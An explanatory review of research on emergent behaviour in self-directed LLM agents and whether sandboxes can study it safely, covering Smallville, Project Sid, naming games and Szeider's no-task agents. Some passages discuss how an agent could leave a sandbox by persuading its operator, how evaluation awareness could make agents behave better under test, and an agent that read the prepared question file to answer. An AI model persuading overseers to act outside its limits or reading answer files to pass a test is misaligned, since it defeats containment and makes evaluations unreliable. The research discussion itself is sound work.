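# Emergent behaviour in self-directed AI agents, and whether a sandbox can study it safely

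## What emergence and sandboxing mean for long-running agents

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, ordinary software carries them out, and the model reads the results before choosing again. Developers use agents to write code, search the web and run errands. Most agents stop when the task is done, but some run for days or months, set their own goals and meet other agents. Some of what these long-running agents do is neither requested nor foreseen, and researchers call this emergent behaviour. Many researchers want to study it inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach or change outside it. Both terms have more than one meaning, so it helps to define them before looking at any experiment.

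### From a model to a long-running agent

A language model alone takes in a text prompt, produces a continuation and retains nothing afterwards. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", which other researchers call a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, reads the model's answer, calls any tool the answer names, tracks the state of the work and repeats these steps without human intervention.

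The usual form of this loop is called ReAct, from "reasoning and acting". The model writes out its reasoning and names an action. The scaffold executes the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it declares the task finished. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) made two additions to this loop, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. First, the model proposes a task for itself before each run, or revises one given by a user. Second, it has two memories. A buffer holds every message of the current run, and the scaffold empties it when the run ends. A file holds whatever the agent has chosen to write down. The file remains for the next run, and the agent reads it before proposing a new task.

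In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran an agent without a stopping point. As soon as the model finishes a response, the scaffold calls it again, and the final response of one cycle becomes a private note at the start of the next. The agent can write, read, search and delete stored memories, and it can message a human operator. Szeider tells the agent in its prompt that it has no external task.

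In both designs, the model stays the same from cycle to cycle and only the text it is given changes. Everything the agent has "learned" is in that text, so it loses whatever it doesn't write down. Nachkov and colleagues found that their agent sometimes completed a task without recording it, then proposed the same task in the next run. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent complied for only one run because it did not store the request.

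### How memory magnifies a small preference

Remembering past work can make an agent repeat itself, just as forgetting it does. Suppose an agent spends each cycle writing either an essay or a computer program, then saves a note about what it did. Its memory starts with one note of each kind, and it has a 55% chance of writing an essay in the first cycle. After that, the chance of each activity is proportional to the square of the number of notes about it. If the agent starts with an essay, it has two essay notes and one program note, so the odds of a second essay are four to one, or 80%. The chance of another essay rises to 90% after the second and 94% after the third. In 54% of runs, the agent never switches from its first activity, and in the rest it also eventually gets stuck on one.

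Without a memory, the same agent would keep writing essays in about 55% of its cycles. With a memory, it gets stuck on either essays or programming, which someone who read only the late part of the log would mistake for a strong, settled preference. This outcome assumes that the pull towards an activity grows with the square of the number of notes about it. If the pull grows only in proportion to the number of notes, the agent does not get stuck on one activity, but each run still settles at its own mix, which varies widely between runs.

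Real agents show something similar. Mengchen Li (2026), in *AutoPersonas*, studied simulated characters whose daily lives a language model generates. The loop can be written in one line:

S(t+1) = revise( S(t), recognise( LLM( assemble( S(t), O(t), X(t) ) ) ) )

Here S is the character's current state, O is the observations collected so far, and X is the candidate events for the day. The scaffold assembles these into a prompt, the model writes some of the character's life from it, and the scaffold picks out what counts as evidence and revises the state. S(t) helps shape the new material, which then serves as evidence about S. An old state can therefore keep confirming itself while the daily text still looks fresh, a failure that Li calls self-locking.

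Li ran the plain version of this loop with eight models for 40 simulated days each, which produced 1,600 events. Within rolling five-day windows, an average of between 95.2% and 97.6% of events repeated a category of action, and every model had passed 90% by day 11. These figures probably overstate the problem, because most people's weeks would also look repetitive in such coarse categories. Sorting the same events by broad theme gave repetition rates of 79% to 88%. Li's company, Latrix, offers a remedy, but the paper withholds how it works as a trade secret, so outsiders can check the repetition figures but not the remedy. Still, all eight models drifted towards repetition without being asked to. An attractor is a pattern that repeated runs settle into from different starting points.

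### What "emergent" means

The definition that fits these cases best comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997). It applies to a system made of many small parts, with a rule for how each part changes from one moment to the next. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the system's external conditions, but only by simulating the changes step by step.

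Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, is very unstable. It grows slowly and irregularly at first, and scatters debris over the grid as it expands. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to let it run, and after 1,103 steps it settles into a stable pattern that fits within 51 by 109 cells. In a rule that Bedau calls Spreading Life, any cell with a living neighbour comes alive and never dies. Nothing in that system is emergent, because it is obvious without a simulation that squares of living cells will expand until they cover everything. Both rules can be stated in a sentence or two, and it is hard to tell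 from the wording which one needs a simulation.

This emergence is "weak" because the parts and the rule produce everything that happens. Philosophers have also defended a strong kind, in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts, but Bedau sees no evidence that science has any use for it. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, so weak emergence is not just a matter of human ignorance.

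For an agent, the rule is the model's weights together with the scaffold's code. The parts are the successive calls to the model, the notes in memory and the messages between agents. Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exists, not just that none has been found, and nobody has proved this for such a system. In practice this makes little difference, because no known calculation can predict from the weights and a prompt what the agent will be doing in its five-hundredth cycle, so anyone who wants to know has to run it.

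The log of a single agent shows what that agent did, but we need many runs to learn what such agents tend to do. Bedau illustrates this in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* with small changes to the rule of Conway's Game of Life. If a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive, every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few stable or blinking fragments. If both birth and survival require exactly two, disorder spreads over the grid from almost any start. These regularities are easy to state and very reliable, but people learned them by watching many runs from different starting patterns.

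Nora Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds a condition to Bedau's requirement that an emergent feature resist derivation. The feature must also be compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing everything that happened. This is a sensible requirement for agent research because it rules out noise, such as ten thousand unpredictable actions in no particular order. A pattern such as "it turns to philosophy in every run" would meet the requirement, since it describes a long log briefly.

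Even with an agreed definition, whether researchers find emergence can depend on how they measure it. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) applied statistical tests to groups of agents and found strong evidence of emergence in groups running on Llama 3.1 70B. With another model, only 3.3% of the groups passed one of the tests at the 5% level, which is no better than chance. A version of that test that corrected for bias and for trends over time detected emergence in one of three conditions.

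Machine learning also uses "emergent" in two other senses. "Emergent abilities" are skills that small models lack and larger ones have. Researchers can find them by comparing how models of different sizes answer a set of exam questions. "Emergent misalignment" is a side effect of training in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated matters. This change is in the weights before any agent starts. Both can affect a long-running agent, because a more able or worse-behaved model makes a different first move, and the agent's loop may magnify the difference. But in the sense that matters for long-running agents, the pattern forms during the run while the weights stay fixed.

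### Emergent or seeded

A simpler explanation for much of what agents do unasked is that somebody indirectly suggested it. The suggestion can come from a prompt, a persona, a list of tools, a user's remark or the model's training text. Such behaviour is seeded, but it can look the same as emergent behaviour in a log.

When Nachkov and colleagues let their agent choose its own tasks, it built a calculator, a password generator, checkers for leap years and palindromes, and several programs that test for perfect squares. These are standard exercises in programming tutorials. The agent explored the files around it only when encouraged to in the prompt. Szeider likewise thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation of the patterns in his runs. His prompt may also have contributed, since it describes the agent as autonomous and existing in cycles, which are obvious subjects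 for an agent with nothing else to do.

The most careful dispute on this point is about a naming game played by groups of agents. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents and had each one pick a symbol from a list. Each gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The pairs kept changing, and no agent was told that it belonged to a population, yet whole populations came to agree on one symbol.

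Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first is that the simulation's code cuts an agent's list down to the last symbol that matched, which makes agreement likely for mechanical reasons. The second is that games of this kind appear in the research literature, and therefore in the training text, so the models may just be reproducing the known result. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most of the models identified a coordination game and stated that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted how the game would end.

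Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked the models a further question, and every answer assumed a single opponent. Sticking with the first success is the best policy for two players. In a population, however, different pairs succeed with different symbols, so there would never be general agreement if all of them stuck to their first success. The reply also cites three results that a memorised script would not easily produce. Agents that showed no preference between symbols when tested alone developed a shared preference as a group. A small minority that always used one symbol could overturn an established convention. Populations running on Llama 3.1 70B sometimes switched from one convention to another without such a minority.

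The reply is convincing about the group but less so about the individual. A model cannot tell from the literature which symbol will win, and a model reciting a known outcome would have no reason to abandon it when a minority held out. But the habit of repeating a success may well come from training text, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that it could, so the two positions are closer than the titles suggest. In Bedau's terms, the origin of the rule that the parts follow does not matter. A pattern can be emergent in the group even if each member's habits came from training text, provided that the pattern itself was in neither the prompt nor the training text.

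That suggests what evidence to look for. Each suspected source of a pattern calls for a different change to the experiment.

| Suspected source | What to change | Result that would implicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, persona or tool list | Reword or remove the suggestive part and run again | The pattern disappears, or follows the new wording |
| Training text | Use a setting that no published text describes, or a model whose training text is known | The pattern fails to appear |
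| Human users | Record every message, or withhold human contact | The pattern starts with human input and stops without it |
| The loop or the group | Wipe the memory, run each agent alone, or alter the population midway | The pattern needs memory or contact, and shifts when the history does |

The test for training text is the hardest to run. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a familiar game with odd symbols would help, because the model can still recognise its structure. An entirely new game would help, but researchers mostly want to study situations that people already know. Asking a model whether it recognises the situation gives weak evidence, because it may recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally.

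Human influence is much easier to trace in a setting the researcher controls than in public. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) had to infer it from when agents posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents wake at regular intervals, so Li took irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting the agent by hand. None of the six sensations that made the site famous began with a clearly autonomous agent.

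### What a sandbox closes

A sandbox gives the researcher that control by blocking some of the traffic between the agents and everything else. There are four kinds of traffic, and sandboxes can differ in which ones they block.

The first is the agent's effects on the outside world. An agent without access to email, money or other people's computers cannot send, spend or delete anything that matters. Szeider's agents could act only by storing memories and writing to the operator. One of them wrote a program to test its own idea but could not run code, so it could only reason about what the program would have done.

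An agent that can't change anything outside its sandbox can still have access to the whole web. What it reads may influence its behaviour and may also reveal details of the experiment. Nachkov and colleagues let their agent work in the folder that held its own source code. When they asked it to predict the user's next question, it found the file listing the prepared questions and took the answer from there.

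Contact between agents in the naming game consists of a single symbol per round, so the researchers know exactly what passed between any two agents. If agents can talk freely, one agent's odd idea can become another's starting point, and tracing a pattern to its origin takes far more work.

Contact with people is the easiest part of a sandbox to overlook. Szeider's operator replied only when an agent wrote to him, but even short replies had an influence. After he mentioned that he was mortal, one agent made finitude the theme of its final cycles. Messaging a person also gives an agent a way out of the sandbox, because it can act on the outside world by persuading its operator to do something.

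No sandbox can remove what an agent learned from its training text, because that is already in the weights when the run begins. Even an agent with no outside connections has learned from a large part of what people have written about lonely machines and simulated worlds. A sandbox's design may also have flaws that let the agent past its limits. Containment means how well those limits hold in practice.

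### The case for sandboxing

If emergent behaviour appears only when agents run, researchers have to run them to study it, including those that may behave badly. In a sound sandbox, an agent can deceive, waste money or wreck its surroundings, and only computing time is lost. Researchers can also let the behaviour continue to see where it leads, whereas on the open internet a responsible person would have to step in at once.

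The researcher can also record everything. Szeider logged each tool call, the model's reasoning, every change to the memory and every exchange with the operator. This matters more for agents than for most software, because an agent's whole history is in its text. With a complete log, the researcher can trace a strange action in the ninth cycle back to the note in the second cycle that led to it.

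Researchers can also start a sandboxed agent from the same state more than once. This is valuable because, under Bedau's definition, the starting state is the only external condition in a closed system that follows a fixed rule. In an open system, every web page and every stranger the agent encounters is also an external condition, and researchers cannot reproduce them. Language models usually involve some chance, so runs from the same start can differ. Szeider ran each of six models three times from the same prompt, for ten cycles each, and one of them, Grok 4, behaved differently each time, even though its randomness setting was zero. Repeating the start still lets researchers count how often each outcome occurs.

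Finally, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. In the naming game, they can add a stubborn minority to a settled population and see whether the convention holds. Li compared two versions of the AutoPersonas loop over 40 days, using the same character and model. Keeping everything else the same takes discipline. Szeider compared different models, but they also ran with somewhat different randomness settings and with response limits ranging from 1,200 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so some differences between them may not come from the models themselves.

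All of this is difficult on the open internet, and some of it is impossible. Li describes Moltbook as a repeat of the classic study of 25 agents in a simulated town, at about a thousand times the scale and with real money, hostile users and no experimental controls.

### Safe and informative are separate questions

A sandbox study can be safe without being informative, and the reverse is also possible. Its safety depends on what the agents could reach and whether anything harmful got out, while its informativeness depends on external validity, meaning how far its results hold in other settings. An agent that can only write notes is about as safe as an agent can be, but it may reveal very little about one with a bank account. A study that lets agents interact freely with the public may teach a great deal but do harm in the process.

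The restrictions that make a sandbox safe often limit the emergent behaviour it can reveal. Szeider reports that across his 18 runs no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to persist beyond its session. That is mildly reassuring, because the agents could at least have asked the operator. But they had no network to reach and nowhere to copy themselves to, and Szeider acknowledges that the safety limits narrowed what they could do. The same result from an agent with a server and a password would be much stronger evidence, but riskier to obtain. Short runs involve a similar trade-off. Ten cycles are cheap and easy to supervise, but too few to show how an open-ended agent, one with no fixed task or end, changes over months. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could also make an agent behave better inside the sandbox than outside.

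A clean safety record therefore doesn't show whether a result will carry over outside the sandbox, and a striking result does not excuse a leak. Reviewers can judge safety by checking which of the four kinds of traffic were open and what passed through them. To judge how informative the result is, they also have to ask which of the closed kinds the behaviour would have needed.

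## Smallville: twenty-five agents in a closed simulated town

The first widely copied society of language model agents was a simulated town called Smallville. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled it with 25 characters who could talk freely to one another but could not reach anything outside the game. The team, from Stanford University and Google, wanted believable characters for games and for trying out social software, and was not testing safety.

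Smallville resembles the computer game The Sims, with houses, a café, a bar, a park and some shops. Each character began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacist who loves to help people, names his wife and son, and gives his opinion of the neighbours. The scaffold splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as one of the agent's first memories. All the agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, because access to GPT-4 was still invitation-only.

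### Choosing what to remember

As an agent moves around, the scaffold records what it does and sees in a memory stream, a dated list of plain sentences such as "the refrigerator is empty". The stream soon grew too long for the prompts that models could take in 2023. Summarising all of it made the agents' answers vague, so the scaffold gives each memory a score and puts only the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

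score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is created. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as a 10. For relevance, the model turns the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the scaffold measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). The scaffold then rescales each score so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights (the αs) to 1.

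Suppose someone asks the agent Tom Moreno about a Valentine's Day party, and he has three memories. The raw values below are invented, and the arrows show the rescaling.

| Tom's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing about the party, 30 hours ago | 0.860 → 0 | 4 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 1 | 1.60 |
| Planning to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, 3 hours ago | 0.985 → 0.93 | 6 → 1 | 0.70 → 0.86 | 2.78 |
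| Seeing an empty refrigerator, 1 hour ago | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.10 → 0 | 1.00 |

The plan to discuss the election ranks first, even though hearing about the party is the closest match to the question. If the prompt had room for only one memory, Tom would know what he meant to do at the party but not that there was one. Something like this did happen when an interviewer asked Tom about the party. He wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there.

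The rescaling gives recency more influence than its formula suggests. Over a 48-hour run, the raw score of an unused memory falls only from 1 to 0.79, but the rescaling stretches that gap across the whole range. Recency also restarts each time the scaffold retrieves a memory, which makes that memory more likely to be retrieved again. This is a mild form of the self-reinforcement that can trap a single agent in one activity.

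Other developers adopted the design. *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, from the open-source simulation library Mesa-LLM, credits Park and colleagues for the rescaling and the weighted sum. Newer models need less of this selection. In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the town with GPT-4.1-mini. They interviewed its agents with GPT-4.1, putting up to 1,000 unedited memories in the interview prompt.

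### Reflection and planning

Retrieval alone gave the agents a shallow view of one another. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a student called Klaus Mueller picked Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added reflections, general conclusions that the model draws from an agent's memories. With reflections, Klaus chose Maria Lopez, who shared his interest in research. The model generated reflections whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, about two or three times a day. The scaffold first prompts the model to list three high-level questions that the latest 100 memories could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions and cites the memories that support them. The conclusions go into the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them.

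Agents also needed plans. When the model chose actions one moment at a time, Klaus had lunch at noon, 12:30 and one o'clock. The scaffold therefore has the model sketch each day in five to eight parts, then break these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. If an agent sees something that calls for a reaction, the model rewrites the rest of the plan. If the reaction is to start a conversation, the model writes each line using the speaker's memories of the other agent. Both agents remember the conversation, which is how news spreads through the town.

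### The party and the election

Park and colleagues planted two pieces of news. They gave Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February, and Sam Moore the intention to run for mayor. They then let the town run for two game days without intervening. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Her friend Maria agreed to help, and that night invited Klaus to the party.

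After the two days, the researchers asked every agent about both pieces of news. The number who knew about the party had risen from one to 13, including Isabella, and the number who knew about Sam's candidacy from one to eight, including Sam. Five of the 12 agents who had heard about the party came, which is fewer than half, although Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) described this as "many" of the guests. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they were busy and four said they were interested but had not planned to go.

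The researchers also asked each agent, at the start and at the end, whether it knew each of the others. The density of acquaintance is the share of all possible pairs in which each agent knows of the other:

density = 2E / (V(V − 1))

Here V is the number of agents and E is the number of pairs who know each other. With 25 agents there are 300 possible pairs, so the rise in density from 0.167 to 0.74 means that the number of pairs who knew each other grew from about 50 to about 222.

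An agent can claim to know something it never heard, so the researchers searched the agents' memory streams for the source of every "yes" answer. They traced every claim to know about the party or the candidacy to a conversation. Of 453 answers about other agents, six were invented. But the researchers describe no such check for the "no" answers. One agent, Rajiv Patel, had heard that Sam was running but told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely, so the news may have reached more agents than the interviews suggest.

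Even agents who correctly answered "yes" could invent details. Isabella knew that Sam was running, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, although the two had never discussed one. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, the work of an 18th-century economist with the same name. The town had no connection to a library or the web, so that detail must have come from the model's training text.

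### Who found the agents believable

Park and colleagues tested which parts of the architecture mattered by asking the agents 25 questions about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises and their views of others. The full system answered, as did three versions with some kinds of memory switched off. A crowdworker also watched a replay of each agent's life and answered in character. Another 100 people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, then watched replays and ranked the five answers to each question by believability. The researchers converted these rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players.

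| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker in character | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the most restricted version. The gap between the full system and that version was reported as eight standard deviations, which does not necessarily mean a large difference. A standard deviation in TrueSkill measures uncertainty about a rating, not how much people's opinions differ, and it shrinks as more rankings come in.

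The test is also weaker evidence about the town than it may seem. All the versions answered from the same two days of history, produced by the full system. Park and colleagues did not rerun the town without reflections or plans, because the runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. So the test shows that reflections and plans improve interview answers, but not that the party could not have happened without them. The crowdworkers were not a demanding comparison either, since the researchers wanted only a basic human standard and had to replace four workers' answers for poor quality.

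An answer can also be believable without being what a real person would do. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026) notes that many simulation studies still rely on superficial or subjective judgements and do not systematically test whether the behaviour matches psychological theory. This matters more now that such simulations are a business. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), the Stanford researchers behind Smallville have founded Simile, a company that forecasts how populations will respond to change. They warned in their original paper that generative agents should never replace real people in studies.

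### How much of it was emergent

The researchers chose the party's host, place, date and time, and wrote Maria's crush on Klaus into her description. They did not script the invitations, the decorating or the guests' decisions to come. Joon Sung Park, the lead author, told Stanford HAI that the team "didn't design anything at a societal level".

That is true, but some of the outcome was predictable. An agent who plans a party and meets customers all day will almost certainly tell some of them about it. In Bedau's terms, this is closer to Spreading Life than to the R pentomino, because anyone could expect the news to spread without running a simulation. The simulation was needed to find out how far it would spread and how many guests would come, which were much harder to predict. But a single run cannot show whether five guests is a typical result.

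The model's training probably helped too. Valentine's Day parties appear in many stories, and developers train chat models to be agreeable. Park and colleagues found their agents overly cooperative. When other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to Isabella's party, she rarely refused, although neither fitted her character. She later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) raises the same doubt about training data that Barrie and Törnberg raised about the naming game, and the Smallville results do not resolve it.

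Small choices in the scaffold also mattered. Choi and colleagues found that the original yes-or-no prompt for starting a conversation was overly sensitive to slight changes in wording, so they replaced it with a score from 0 to 10, which the scaffold turns into a probability. News in Smallville spreads through conversations, so the original prompt could affect how far it spreads. They also found that when the model gave an invalid answer, which happened often, the scaffold fell back on a fixed action such as going to the park. A crowd in the park could therefore result from errors rather than a shared wish to go there.

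### What a closed town can and cannot show

With a complete log, the researchers could trace an invitation from one agent to the next, and the evaluators could replay any agent's life. Users could also change the simulated world with a sentence. If someone set Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and made a new breakfast.

For a controlled experiment, Choi and colleagues ran the same town up to the night of 13 February and then split it into two copies. In one copy, the agents read a news article about swine flu before planning the next day, and in the other they did not. The team did this three times. An average of 1.33 guests came to the party in the copies with the article, fewer than in the copies without it, though the number varied considerably between runs. Agents who read the article also visited fewer public places and had fewer conversations. In one run, the team added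 a third copy with an article about diabetes, which is not infectious, and the agents did not withdraw in the same way. The team seeded the agents' caution with the swine flu article, but could measure its effect on the town by comparing the copies.

Nothing harmful got out of Smallville, but the agents met no hostile strangers and had no real money, accounts or tools, and so nothing to gain or lose. Park and colleagues suspected that a carefully written conversation could convince an agent that a made-up event had happened, but they left this for others to test.

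The run was also short, covering only two game days, which cost thousands of dollars and took several days to compute. The agents already showed signs of drift, such as Isabella's new interest in literature. As they learned about more places, some began having lunch at the bar, which was meant for evenings. A longer run might have magnified these changes or corrected them. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues later ran simulated towns for fifteen real days (*Emergence World*, 2026), including one that mixed models from several companies.

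### Larger populations in Minecraft

In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera put groups of agents into Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the server, so the results on culture come from a single run with 500.

The strongest evidence of emergence came from smaller groups. Thirty agents with the same personality and goal of surviving and building an efficient village took on different roles within 20 minutes. Some farmed, some mined and others stood guard, and they mostly kept to these roles. When the researchers removed the software that let agents keep track of one another's intentions, the roles became more alike and did not last. Since the agents all had the same instructions, this suggests that the division of labour depended on contact between them.

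Other results were more heavily seeded. In one experiment, Altera gave the agents a 20% tax, a voting system and three campaigners who were for or against taxation. With campaigners against it, the agents voted to lower the tax to between 5% and 10%, and their payments fell to 9%. When the researchers blocked changes to the law, payments stayed the same. The agents followed and amended a legal system that Altera had given them.

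Altera also planted 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, and told them to convert other agents. It counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. The number of converts rose throughout the two-hour run. But the total could never fall, because agents could not stop being converts, and an agent that used one of these words to make fun of the priests would also have counted.

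*Project Sid* acknowledges that its models cannot show how democracy, money or communication systems would arise from scratch, because they learned from existing human knowledge. Adding more agents would not remove this limit.

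## Agents with no task, told to do what they want

In 2025 Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien in Vienna, ran single agents on six models and recorded what they did. He gave them no jobs, families or party to plan, as the characters of Smallville had, and his prompt includes the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want".

Each agent ran for ten cycles and could consult only its notes and a human operator. The scaffold compared the agent's latest reflections with its earlier ones and warned the agent when they became too similar, though this rarely happened within ten cycles.

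### Builders, experimenters and philosophers

Szeider sorted the 18 runs, three for each model, into three groups. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked on it over several cycles. In four, it ran experiments on itself, and in the other seven, it philosophised about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
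| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

GPT-5 and o3, both made by OpenAI, built something in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in every run. Szeider calls these models deterministic, but three runs each are too few to show that. An agent that philosophises 70% of the time would still have about a one in three chance of doing so in all three runs. The evidence that the models differ from one another overall is stronger. If every model had followed the patterns at random, at the rates seen across all runs, there would have been only about a 3% chance of three or more of the six models each sticking to a single pattern.

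The groups also overlap. Szeider counts one Grok run as a project because the agent built a system that treated emotions as memory functions, but he notes that the run had philosophical undertones. One of the philosophical Opus runs included experiments in forgetting. Szeider based the categories on the same 18 runs he sorted into them and does not describe a check by a second person, so another reader might get somewhat different counts.

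Some of the projects were elaborate. One o3 agent started with the scent trails that ants use to find routes, then proposed a "negative" scent to mark bad routes. It turned this idea into an algorithm, analysed a small example mathematically and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so in its last cycle it read through the code and found four bugs. Szeider reports no test of whether the algorithm works.

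### One run from start to finish

In one such run, a Gemini agent that experimented on itself began by asking the operator what it was for. The operator replied that the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them". The agent then chose emergence as its first subject.

Over the next cycles, the agent asked for examples of emergence. The operator gave some classic ones and mentioned that emergence in AI is controversial. The agent applied the idea to itself, treating its tools as the simple rules and its ability to learn and reason as what emerged from them. In the sixth and seventh cycles, it combined its notes into a description of itself and designed a test of whether it could still predict what it would do next if its behaviour was emergent.

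The agent predicted that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator about predictability in complex systems. Instead, it started that cycle by reading its description of itself. It wrote that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to do this, and called the failed prediction an exciting discovery. In the tenth cycle it made an easier prediction, that its first action in the next cycle would involve its memory rather than the operator.

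A more ordinary explanation for the failed prediction is that an agent that depends on stored notes has good reason to read them before doing anything else. The agent's choice of emergence as its subject can be traced to the operator, who had used the word "emerges" in a reply shortly before. However, nothing in the prompt or the replies that Szeider describes suggested that the agent should test whether it could predict its own behaviour, so that test is a better candidate for emergent behaviour than the choice of subject.

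### What the prompt and the operator supplied

In the March lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) described the set-up as having no task, goal or audience, so that "whatever emerges comes from the model". This overlooks the influence of the prompt and the operator.

According to the prompt, the agent is "designed for continuous exploration" and must choose what to explore. An agent that did nothing for ten cycles would have disobeyed, even though it was told to do what it wanted. The agent had no web access and no files, so it had little to explore except its general knowledge, its notes and itself. Being told that it exists in cycles probably also influenced what it explored. One Opus agent wrote in its first cycle that it was "simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter", and went on to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after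 every plank has been replaced.

All six models received the same prompt, so its wording alone cannot explain why GPT-5 designed templates while Opus discussed identity. But it may explain what the runs had in common. For example, every agent repeatedly reflected and planned because Szeider's scaffold passed each cycle's output to the next through a "reflection and plan" template, though he describes the pattern as spontaneous.

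The operator's influence is harder to measure. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini wrote to him most often, and none of their nine runs was a project. GPT-5 and o3 wrote to him much less, and all of their runs were projects. Conversations about an agent's purpose may encourage it to examine itself, or an agent that is already examining itself may have more to ask. Runs without an operator would help distinguish these explanations, but Szeider did not include any.

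The operator's replies changed the direction of some runs. When the Opus agent linked its own nature to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof, he challenged the connection. The agent conceded that it tended to make "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and moved on to scientific theories of consciousness. Without his objection, it might have pursued the analogy for several more cycles.

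### What no agent did

The 18 agents never asked for more capabilities or tried to persist, and Szeider notes that they also did not complain about their limited tools or about existing only in cycles. The philosophers among them worked these limits into their theories, and one set of notes described tool failures as "existential stress tests". The experimenters switched tools off on purpose to see what would happen, while the builders logged errors and moved on.

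He suggests that current models, when given freedom, may act within their limits rather than try to escape them. The evidence for this is thin, given the safety limits he acknowledges. The prompt also presents the cycles as a fact of the agent's existence, and a behaviour that occurs in one run out of fifty would probably not appear in 18 runs.

Nachkov and colleagues gave their self-directed agent more freedom, letting it run code and write files in the folder that held its own program. They mention no attempt to alter that program. But the agent did not connect the program with itself; it could find the right file when asked which prompt "the agent" used, but not when asked about "you". An agent that doesn't recognise its own code has no obvious reason to protect or improve it, so this result may not hold for a more capable model.

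In the published account, this agent kept to its tutorial-style programs and did not philosophise. Nachkov and colleagues found that its choice of tasks was very sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt encouraged it to explore its files, it often got stuck rereading the same ones. It sometimes forgot which tasks it had done, so its tasks were most varied when the prompt told it to record each one, along with the action taken and the outcome.

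Almost everything differed between this study and Szeider's, so the contrast between their agents doesn't show a difference in character. Nachkov and colleagues used a model with only four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), gave it a code interpreter and urged it to be curious about its files. Szeider used large commercial models with no way to run code. Nachkov and colleagues report their observations without counts. In both studies, the "free" agents mostly used what was at hand. The agent with a code interpreter wrote small programs, and many of those with only notes and an operator wrote about themselves.

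### Asking the models about experience

After the tenth cycle, Szeider asked each agent to rate its own experience on a ten-point scale, from none to an inner life as rich as a mature human's. He then gave each run's history to the other five models and asked them the same question, so they were rating "themselves" based on a history that another model had generated. With 18 histories and six models, this produced 108 ratings.

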